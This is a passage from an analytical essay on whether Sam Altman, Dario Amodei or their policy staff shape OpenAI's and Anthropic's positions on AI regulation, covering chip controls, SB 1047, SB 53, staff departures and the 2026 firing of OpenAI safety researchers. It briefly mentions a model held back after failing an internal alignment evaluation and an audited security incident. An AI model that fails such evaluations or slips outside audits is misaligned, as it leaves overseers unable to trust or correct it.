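| May 2025 | Senate | "Disastrous" | Federal standards not necessary |
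| June 2026 | Members of Congress | Opposed | More money and scientists for federal testers |
| October 2026 | Politico | Opposed for models behind the frontier | Required for frontier models |

*Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June Altman wanted the Commerce Department to hire experts in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. In September he told Axios that working closely with government safety institutes would become more important as models improved (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). In October he called a new AI accord backed by Trump "much better than nothing" and said more would be needed (*Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*, Stan, 2026).

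The Politico interview is the fullest statement of Altman's recent views. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese summary, reports that he wanted limits and tests for frontier models but no licenses for models a generation or two behind them, even if some bad things happened as a result. This is fairly consistent with his 2023 proposal, which also covered only models above a certain level of ability, but he has changed his mind about how much power the government should have over the strongest models.

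OpenAI's position moved from licensing to voluntary cooperation and then to mandatory testing, all under Altman as chief executive, so his presence can't explain those changes. Changes in his opinions might, but they would need explaining too. They could have come from his staff, his business, the election or the growing abilities of the models.

Sam Altman's beliefs about the dangers of AI don't determine his position on regulation either. In February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Someone who believes that could want strict licensing, or could want a company he trusts to stay ahead of the others.

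Aronoff (2026) argues in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and character instead of how to regulate their companies. That is a good reason to give leaders' actions more weight than their statements. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed an internal alignment evaluation is better evidence that its leaders take the risk seriously than anything Altman told the Senate. According to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*, Altman said in September that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. But a company can be careful with its own models and still oppose a law requiring such care.

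### Amodei's views and Anthropic's requests

Amodei's views have changed less than Altman's, and he has written about them at length. The table compares what he has said under his own name with what Anthropic has formally asked for or supported.

| Subject | Amodei | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| H20 chips for China | Wanted a ban (January 2025) | Asked the White House to restrict them (March 2025) |
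| Diffusion Rule | A "less immediate concern" (February 2025) | Defended it in detail (April 2025) |
| Moratorium on state laws | Opposed it in an essay (June 2025) | Was already lobbying against it (May 2025) |
| Disclosure laws | Warned that transparency alone would be too weak (August 2024) | Endorsed SB 53 (September 2025) |
| Power to block dangerous models | Supported it in an essay (June 2026) | Supported it in its framework (June 2026) |
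| Overriding state laws | Federal rules should mainly be a minimum (written after the draft leaked) | Circulated a draft that overrode several state laws (leaked October 2026) |

Amodei and Anthropic agree on the H20, the moratorium and the power to block models. Amodei clearly spoke first only on the H20, so the agreement on the other two could also mean that his staff persuaded him.

The three mismatches are more informative. On the Diffusion Rule, the company came to care about an issue its chief executive had considered less urgent, and by the end of May a former official who had helped design the rule was advising the company. This is the most likely case of staff influence. SB 53 looks more like a compromise that Amodei himself accepted, since a stricter bill would probably have met another veto. On the draft bill, Amodei disagreed with his own staff's wording, but he said so publicly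 only after the draft leaked.

Amodei's 2024 prediction that stricter rules might make sense in two or three years is better evidence of his influence. Anthropic asked for such rules roughly on that schedule, after replacing both its head of policy and its head of state policy. That timing would be quite a coincidence if the policy heads had been setting the company's direction.

Jack Clark, Anthropic's first head of policy, was also one of its founders, so it is hard to separate leaders from staff in his case. He had been a technology journalist before joining OpenAI, where he became policy director. A background in journalism would not lead us to expect support for chip controls or state safety bills. His position as a founder matters more, because he was already one of the people whom a policy chief hired from outside would have to persuade.

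Clark could also say things an ordinary lobbyist would have avoided. David Sacks responded to his October 2025 essay about being afraid of AI by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. Amodei defended the company's positions that month and Clark kept his job, which would be surprising if the leadership had disagreed with the essay.

Sarah Heck has since taken over as head of public policy, and Clark, a founder, has moved to another job at Anthropic. In the following months, the company asked for tougher federal rules and kept asking for chip controls. The change of policy chief therefore didn't soften its positions, though Clark can still be consulted.

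### When OpenAI's employees disagreed

When employees and leaders disagree, the outcome can show who prevails. OpenAI has had several such public disputes, and Anthropic has had few. When the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left in early 2026, Sharma wrote of seeing "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" but did not name a policy in the words Lapowsky quotes.

The clearest dispute over a position concerned SB 1047. OpenAI announced its opposition on August 21, 2024. In early September, a group of its employees signed an open letter asking Newsom to support the bill. A former employee told Lapowsky that some longtime staff thought the bill was fairly mild and were surprised that the company opposed it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter against the bill, but he sent staff a note encouraging them to sign the open letter if they wanted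 to.

Kwon's note was tolerant by the standards of most companies, and it did OpenAI little harm, because the company kept its position and Newsom vetoed the bill. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, researchers who had already resigned, were harsher. In a letter quoted in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024), they wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

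The former employee blamed the policy team, saying it had "gone too far off leash". If so, the team was acting more aggressively than someone above it intended, much like the lobbyists Rogan Kersh followed. But Kwon, a senior executive, signed the letter against the bill, so the team was not acting alone. Researchers who disagreed could not change the position, but the dispute doesn't show whether Altman, Kwon or the policy team had chosen it.

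Two later departures were about research rather than a bill. Miles Brundage, a longtime policy researcher, left in October 2024 and wrote that the limits on what he could publish "have become too much". The economist Tom Cunningham left in 2025. WIRED reported that he expressed concern in his farewell message that the company was stifling its economic research and turning the team into an advocacy arm. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, wouldn't discuss individual departures but defended the team's analysis as rigorous. She credited Lehane with pushing to hire the company's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who had held a similar post in Biden's Commerce Department.

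Departures change a company's composition as much as hiring does. The former employee said that Lehane's growing influence was part of why some safety-focused employees left. If people who dislike a company's positions keep leaving, those who remain will increasingly agree with it. A count taken afterwards would show a good match between staff and positions because the positions had affected who stayed.

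The most serious dispute came in the fall of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

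OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. The employees' accounts are more specific:

- Korbak said the company told him, without putting it in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and hadn't acted on her request to remove it.
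- Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press and said the firings were making colleagues afraid to speak. They also worried that OpenAI might use the case to limit outside auditors' access. OpenAI answered that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

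An outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel investigation, and the three researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed. Either way, the dispute was about handling information, not about what OpenAI should ask governments to do. A few weeks earlier, the company had called for mandatory national safety rules, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that its leaders removed the safety staff to oppose regulation. Altman told Politico that he supported outside testing but that people had to respect confidentiality agreements. If OpenAI starts asking for weaker rules on outside audits, the researchers' warning will look more convincing.

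OpenAI employees have prevailed at least twice. In 2023 their threat to leave put Altman back in charge, and in 2026 Greg Brockman backed away from a second large political donation after an uproar inside the company. Neither case involved a formal position on a bill. They show that OpenAI's leaders will give way when enough employees object, but only some of the staff objected over SB 1047.

In all these disputes the employees were researchers or engineers, or worked alongside them. A disagreement between OpenAI's policy chief and Altman over which position to take would better show whether policy staff have influence of their own, but no such case is public.

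### Leaders choose their policy chiefs

Such disagreements are rare partly because leaders choose the people who run policy, and a chief executive who picks someone with similar views won't often have to overrule them. Altman had known Lehane slightly for years and had watched him work during the crisis before giving him a job. Anthropic's first policy chief was one of its founders, and the company chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from its own trust.

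The staffing and leadership explanations are therefore partly the same. Suppose that Lehane did persuade OpenAI to fight state laws harder. He could do so only because Altman, who knew his reputation, hired him. We could credit Lehane, whose skills made the campaign possible, or Altman, who wanted that kind of campaign, but the campaign would have depended on both.

If Altman had chosen another policy chief, OpenAI would probably still have opposed SB 1047. A different chief executive could have had a larger effect, because that person might have chosen different goals as well as a different policy chief. At Anthropic, Amodei spent weeks on SB 1047 himself, so replacing him would probably have changed more than replacing Hank Dempsey, who signed the first letter.

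Leaders' views also explain the disagreement between the companies better than staff backgrounds do. In *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'*, Kanchwala reports that Altman said there was "a lot of daylight" between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation. Altman thought society should accept limited harm in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, but never the risk of catastrophe. He accused Anthropic of wanting one laboratory to control AI and hand out the benefits. That is a rival's description, and Anthropic's proposals would also give the government power over Anthropic's own models. But the underlying difference matches what the companies ask for. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model, while Altman has asked Congress not to require government approval.

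Altman and Anthropic also differ on chips. Altman told Politico that restricting hardware wouldn't solve the long-term problem, partly because companies can send model weights over a network. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still seeking tighter export controls in July 2026.

Even so, comparing two companies and two men can't rule out the effects of other differences between them. A lab that replaced its chief executive but kept its policy chief would provide a much better test. OpenAI might have done so if its board had stood by its decision to remove Altman in November 2023, although Lehane, who was working to bring Altman back, would have been unlikely to stay and advise a successor.
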